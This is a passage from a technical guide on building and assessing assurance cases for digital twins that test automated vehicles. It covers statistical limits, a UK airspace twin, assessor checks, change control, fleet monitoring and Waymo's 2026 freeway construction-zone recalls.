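| Models: errors in braking, delay and detection distance stay within their tolerances | 40 measured stops; delays logged on the car's own computer; 200 approaches to a dummy | The errors may be small on average but large in a few runs |
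| Verdicts: the twin reports a failure when the real car would fail | 60 paired tests near the boundary; the real car fails 30, and the twin reports all 30 | The team had to provoke the failures |
| Statistics: the estimated failure rate allows for the small number of real tests | 300 real encounters with crossing pedestrians, without a failure | The true rate could still be almost 1% |
| People: the testers know the twin's limits | Training records; an exercise in which testers have to find runs outside the scope | Testers may overlook a limit when a release date is near |
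| Records: another engineer can reproduce any result | Stored versions and settings; dated tolerances | A repeatable result can still be wrong |

The twin detected all 30 failures, which is enough to show a detection rate of at least 90% for failures of that kind. A car good enough to release will almost never fail within the scope, so the team caused these failures by moving the dummy closer and limiting the brake pressure. If version 8 has a different fault, such as mistaking a pedestrian in a reflective jacket for a road sign, the 30 failures are no evidence that the twin would reproduce it. The team can add pairs with other causes of failure, or narrow the claim to failures caused by late detection and weak braking.

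The statistical doubt is more serious. If a car meets 50 crossing pedestrians a day, a 1% failure rate means one failure every two days. Another million virtual passes would not lower the upper limit on the failure rate, but 20 cars with safety drivers could collect 30,000 encounters in a month. If the cars handled all of them without a failure, the limit would fall to one in 10,000, or one failure per car every 200 days.

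The case therefore has good evidence that the car stops in time once it has detected the pedestrian, but much weaker evidence on how often it misses one. The team should narrow the top claim to the stopping margin and look for other evidence on missed detections. If the team can neither resolve a doubt nor narrow the claim, it should record the doubt where the person who signs the release will read it.

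### How the twin's case joins the vehicle's safety case

Op den Camp and de Gelder explain that the vehicle's safety case needs different kinds of support for different requirements. For a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, the manufacturer supplies a table of all the tests and their results, and shows how it chose the tests. For a general one, such as avoiding every reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, it also has to argue which collisions those are. Some requirements, such as keeping a steady position in the lane to avoid confusing other drivers, have no strict measure. For these, the manufacturer describes how the car behaves in relevant scenarios, and the authority can make spot checks.

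Virtual results can appear in all three places, and each result should refer to the version of the twin's case that supports it. For example, a row in the test table might record a virtual pass for an adult crossing at 5 km/h in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the twin's case supports this result only on a dry road, a row for a wet road needs a track test.

Conditions often get lost when someone summarises the twin's assurance case in the vehicle's safety case. For example, the twin's case may cover only dry daylight, but the summary says "simulation shows that the car stops for pedestrians". If the operational design domain (ODD) includes light rain, the safety case then has a hidden gap. Copying the conditions into the safety case word for word prevents this.

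Double counting is harder to notice. A team may calibrate its brake model with 40 track stops and then list the same stops in the safety case as physical evidence that agrees with the simulation. They agree partly because the model was fitted to those stops. If the track's asphalt has more grip than the route's, both the simulation and the track stops will underestimate the stopping distance on the route.

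The same comparison may also have to support results from several test beds, such as a simulator, a hardware rig and a track. Latham (2026), in *Don't believe everything that you see on-screen*, proposes a correlation process that links the credibility of a simulation platform to the vehicle's safety argument and does not depend on the test bed. A manufacturer that changes suppliers could then repeat the comparison on the new platform without restructuring the argument.

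### The assurance case for a twin of UK airspace

The twin that Keane and colleagues describe covers the high-altitude airspace controlled from London. The Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, built it to train and test AI agents that direct aircraft. The assurance case's goal claim is that the twin is accurate and faithful enough for this use. Keane and colleagues do not claim to have proved this, and describe the case as a map of the evidence they still need. The case also leaves out safety, which they would have to add before anyone used the twin in live operations.

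Eleven claims fall under four strategies, which form a chain of comparisons. A road team could build the same chain:

| Comparison | Airspace twin | Possible equivalent for a road twin |
|---|---|---|
| Source data with the real world | Radar tracks, controllers' instructions and weather | Sensor logs, surveyed road positions and measured friction |
| Virtual copy with source data | Replayed flights with the radar record | A replayed drive with its log |
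| Prediction with replay | Predicted flight paths with replayed ones | Simulated stops and traffic with replayed ones |
| Software at work in the twin | Performance and plans of the AI agents | Passes and failures of the driving software |

Comparing one step at a time shows where an error comes from. For example, the airspace twin treats an instruction to fly at a given speed "or greater" as one to fly at exactly that speed. Engineers who check the replay can find this simplification before they blame the model that predicts flight paths. But each step relies on the one before, so if the clock in a car's log is wrong, a replay can match the log perfectly and still misplace the car.

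*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the evidence, comparing predictions for descending Boeing 737-800s with what the aircraft did over one week of traffic. The twin's average error in descent rate was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard industry model, and its average error in airspeed was 17 knots, compared with 23. This meets the minimum that Keane and colleagues set, which is to beat the standard model, but it does not establish that the twin is accurate enough. An error of 566 feet per minute lasting one minute would make the predicted height wrong by more than half of the 1,000 feet that normally separate two aircraft.

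Keane and colleagues also checked whether the twin reproduces the spread of real descents. The simulated and real distributions of the time an aircraft takes to reach the bottom of its descent differed by 31.8 seconds. For a single quantity like this, the measure they used equals the area validation metric described earlier. They set no limit for the difference because they think a sensible limit depends on the aircraft type and the amount of data. Instead, they look at whether the curves are similar and whether the model improves on its earlier versions. That approach is reasonable for research, but an assessor could not use it to reject a twin.

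The evidence on training exercises is better suited to an assurance case. Trainee controllers had run each of 31 exercises 32 times on their college's simulator. Pepper and colleagues gave the same instructions to the aircraft in the twin and measured the distance between each aircraft's simulator and twin positions every six seconds. Instructors had suggested that errors below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km) horizontally would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft. The average errors in all 31 exercises were well below both limits.

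Those limits come from the decision, as they should in a road twin. But each result is an average over all aircraft, times and runs, which could hide a large error for one aircraft. The assurance case recommends finding the largest error on each flight. The reference is another simulator, which is appropriate for copying a training course but provides no evidence about real flights.

A road team can reuse the structure of the airspace case and write separate claims for separate conditions. Keane and colleagues divide their claims by aircraft type and phase of flight, and a road team should likewise treat cyclists, darkness and rain separately. Little of the evidence applies to roads. NATS has records of more than 20 million flights, and most aircraft follow filed plans and a controller's instructions, whereas pedestrians do not file plans before crossing a street. The airspace twin also gives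 the AI agents aircraft positions as data, so its case does not have to address whether a camera or lidar would detect anything. The agents do not yet control live traffic, so the case has no equivalent of paired tests.

### What an assessor should ask, sample and rerun

Assessors of the vehicle's safety concept in the European Union must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, under the European Commission's rules. The Commission does not name simulation among the specific skills, so an authority should make sure that someone on the team can read a validation report. The assessor can then proceed as follows:

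1. Ask which decision the twin supports, which conditions are excluded, and who would be hurt if the twin were wrong.
2. Pick one important virtual pass and trace it down to the measurements, checking every version and date on the way.
3. Sample other results at random. If 59 results all trace correctly, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rest do not.
4. Watch some of the sampled runs.
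5. Have the manufacturer rerun several results from stored settings. Any difference needs an explanation, even if the simulated traffic behaves randomly.
6. Change the tests, for example by moving a pedestrian's starting point, and ask for scenarios that are missing.
7. Choose scenarios for the track, collect the twin's predictions for them, and only then let the car drive.

Watching the runs is worthwhile because automated checks mostly cover the format of a scenario file. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review of ways to measure scenario sets, points out that a correctly formatted file can describe two vehicles driving through each other.

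For the changed tests, an assessor could use an SAE proposal recorded by GlobalAutoRegs. It would let assessors vary starting conditions, parameter ranges and assumptions about the environment, up to the edge of the ODD. They might also examine how the car behaves when it leaves the ODD. The toolchain would have to be capable of simulating the variations. That limit is sensible, but scenarios that a twin cannot simulate will then need a track test, or they will be left out of the assessment.

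Some patterns in the file should make an assessor look more closely:

| Warning sign | Why it matters | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| The real car passed every paired test | The twin's ability to find failures is unknown | Pairs near the boundary |
| A tolerance has a later date than the results | The team may have fitted the tolerance to the twin's error | Earlier versions and the reason for the change |
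| The file reports millions of virtual miles or scenarios | The total does not show which conditions are missing | The share of a fixed list of conditions that the tests cover |
| The validation report and the test results name different versions | The report may not apply | Reruns in the validated version |
| There are no invalid or failed runs | Someone may have removed them | The complete run log |
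| The file gives only averages | A few large errors may be hidden | The worst runs, with their causes |

*Scenario Metrics* gives the reasoning behind the third row. A useful measure of coverage is a percentage that can reach 100%, but there is no total number of miles or scenarios to divide by. A percentage can still mislead if the list of conditions is incomplete, so the assessor should examine the list before the score.

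A perfect record is suspicious. If a sound model has a 95% chance of meeting its tolerance in each of 100 independent comparisons, it will meet all 100 only 0.6% of the time. The team may have set very loose tolerances or left out the failures.

### The manufacturer's evidence and independent tests

Only the manufacturer can produce most of this evidence, because it has the driving software, the sensor data and the engineers who know why a model leaves something out. An outside laboratory would need years to repeat the work, and by then the software would have changed many times. If the laboratory used its own simulator, it would have to validate that too. Manufacturers also have a strong interest in finding their own mistakes, since a fatal crash can end a driverless service.

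The people who choose the scenarios, the tolerances and the results to report also want to release the car. Even honest engineers who expect a twin to be right will look harder for a mistake in a track test that contradicts it than in one that agrees. In the airspace project, college instructors supplied the limits for the training exercises instead of the people who built the twin. That separation is useful, although the college belongs to NATS, a partner in the project.

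A small number of independent tests can catch common errors but will probably miss rare ones. Suppose 10% of the twin's passes are false. If the assessor picks 20 virtual passes at random and repeats them on a track, the chance of finding at least one false pass is 88%. If only 1% are false, the chance is 18%. Twenty track tests without a false pass therefore do not confirm a manufacturer's claim that the twin is almost never wrong.

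Independent testers are most useful when the manufacturer supplies most of the evidence and the testers choose a few tests themselves, some at random and some near the boundary. They keep their choice secret until the twin is frozen, so the manufacturer can't tune the twin to those tests. This takes days on a track instead of years. It also suits authorities with few simulation specialists, and American carmakers say that all authorities have too few. Where the safety case relies on the twin for something no track can reproduce, an independent expert should also examine the models and data.

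### Changes that reopen the case

A case supports one decision about one set of versions. In the EU, the manufacturer must report changes that are likely to invalidate a model's validation, but it first has to recognise them. The team can prepare a list:

| Change | Claims to reopen | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New driving software | Verdicts and statistics; also models if detection changed | Paired tests near the boundary; delay on the car's computer |
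| New or moved sensor | Models and verdicts | Real and simulated sensor data from the same scene |
| New map of the same roads | Scope and models | Lane positions, slopes and sight lines where the map changed |
| New area | Scope, models, verdicts and statistics | Road surfaces, signs and how local people drive and cross |
| New season | Scope and models | Low sun, leaves on the road, winter clothing and tyres |
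| New simulator version | Models, verdicts and records | Problems with known answers; reruns of stored tests |
| New learned model, such as a traffic or image generator | Every claim that relies on its output | The full validation of that model |

A twin's errors depend on the driving software it tests, as the small-car experiments with two kinds of software showed. Teams are most likely to misjudge this kind of change, because the twin itself stays the same when the driving software is updated. After an update, the brake model's validation can stand, but the evidence on verdicts needs at least a sample of new paired tests.

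Learned models need a stricter rule, because a supplier can retrain one without changing any feature a user would notice. Keane and colleagues use large language models to write air traffic scenarios, and their assurance case has a separate claim for each language model. The season of the data also matters. Their flight predictor was trained on data from July to September 2019 and tested for accuracy on a week starting 1 July 2019, so the result is weak evidence about winter traffic.

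To choose what to recheck, the team should find all the evidence that depends on the changed part and estimate how far the change could move the result that matters. If the result could move by more than the remaining margin, the claim must be checked again. Suppose the cars get winter tyres, and track tests show that they now brake at 5.5 m/s² on dry asphalt instead of 6. The evidence on detection and delay still applies, so the team need only repeat the braking measurements and the tests that depend on them. With the new value, the virtual car stops 5.5 metres before the pedestrian, less than the 6.7 metres the pass rule requires. The team would have to limit the car to about 48 km/h on those tyres or find better ones.

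Small changes can also add up. If the team accepts any simulator release whose stopping distances differ from the previous release's by less than 0.2 metres, ten releases could shorten the simulated distances by almost 2 metres even though each one passed the check. The team should compare new releases with the original track measurements and repeat the full validation at fixed intervals, even if every change looked harmless.

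### Version records

The team can keep the assurance case valid after a change only if it knows what each piece of evidence depends on. The European Commission requires the manufacturer to trace every simulation output to its setup, deliver the simulation handbook with the matching toolchain release, and maintain the handbook for as long as anyone uses the models. The approved driving software has its own identification number.

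The record for each virtual result should include the random-number settings, the calibration data and the computer used, as well as the versions and dates listed in the earlier requirements. A supplier may host a learned model on its servers and replace it without notice, so the manufacturer needs a stored copy or a contract that keeps the old version available. Otherwise, it may be unable to rerun the simulations behind its approval evidence a year later.

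These records matter again after an accident. Investigators will want to know what the twin predicted when the company released the car, and they can't learn that from the current twin because engineers have improved it since.

### Comparing predictions with events on the road

The Commission requires manufacturers to report critical occurrences without delay, including crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. They have a month to report certain other occurrences that need a remedy, such as driving outside the ODD. Each year they must also show that performance on the road is consistent with their pre-launch assessment. A manufacturer can do this convincingly only if it wrote down its predictions before the launch.

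Crashes are too rare for a quick check of the twin's predictions against the fleet's record, so the team can compare hard braking instead. Suppose the twin predicts one hard stop for every 500 crossings. In 10,000 crossings, the fleet should have about 20. If it has 31, the team should investigate, because a count that high would occur only 1.3% of the time if the prediction were right. A count as low as 10 would be about as unlikely, and the team should investigate that too, since the cars may be braking less often because they are failing to detect pedestrians.

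The team should also rebuild individual events in the twin, using the software that was driving at the time. If the virtual car does what the real one did, the team can add the event to the test set. If the real car failed and the virtual car passes, the team has found a false pass. Reported events are not a fair sample, so the team should also rebuild some randomly chosen ordinary drives.

Op den Camp and de Gelder want in-service monitoring to indicate early when a car responds differently from the system that passed its assessment. CERTAIN, a European research project that runs until 2028, is developing methods for this. Even good monitoring finds an error only after the car has driven with it. Keane and colleagues make the same point about checking a twin against live data. The assurance case should therefore state in advance what happens when events differ from the twin's predictions,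 for example that the fleet slows down at crossings until the team finds the cause.

### Adding freeway construction closures to a twin

Events on the road can add conditions to a twin, as Waymo's experience on American freeways shows. In June 2026 the company recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software reportedly could not recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026), and some had passed ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The company updated its software and paused freeway service (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*,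 2026).

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into another construction closure, on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department noted the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The department will lift the ban only when Waymo demonstrates an effective remedy.

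These events are not evidence that Waymo's simulations were wrong. They do show why a developer should test a remedy on many kinds of closure instead of only the one that caused the last incident. A developer could add the condition to its twin in these steps:

1. Describe what varies: the type of closure, the spacing of cones, the position of signs, the light, the presence of workers or police, and whether the car's map includes the closure.
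2. Rebuild a real incident and run the old software in it. The virtual car should enter the closure. If it doesn't, the twin lacks whatever caused the incident and can't yet be used to test the remedy.
3. Run the new software in the same incident and in the variations. Four types of closure, five cone spacings, three light conditions, two states of the map, and police present or absent make 240 combinations.
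4. Repeat some of them on a closed track, including cases where the twin's car only just stays out.

A car that stays out of the closure but stops dead in a fast lane should fail the test, because it has created a different danger. The tests should also include cones on the hard shoulder beside an open lane, where the car should keep driving.

In Europe, some of this testing is compulsory. If the ODD includes motorways, the Commission's minimum physical tests include road works marked with signs and cones, access restrictions, and exits blocked by vehicles or obstacles. A few such tests would reveal a car that never recognises closures, but not one that misses them occasionally. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, a developer would need it to encounter about 3,000 real closures, with safety drivers on board, and enter none of them. Until the twin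 has reproduced the incidents and matched the track results, freeway closures belong on its list of excluded conditions, and passing simulated tests cannot count as evidence that the remedy works.
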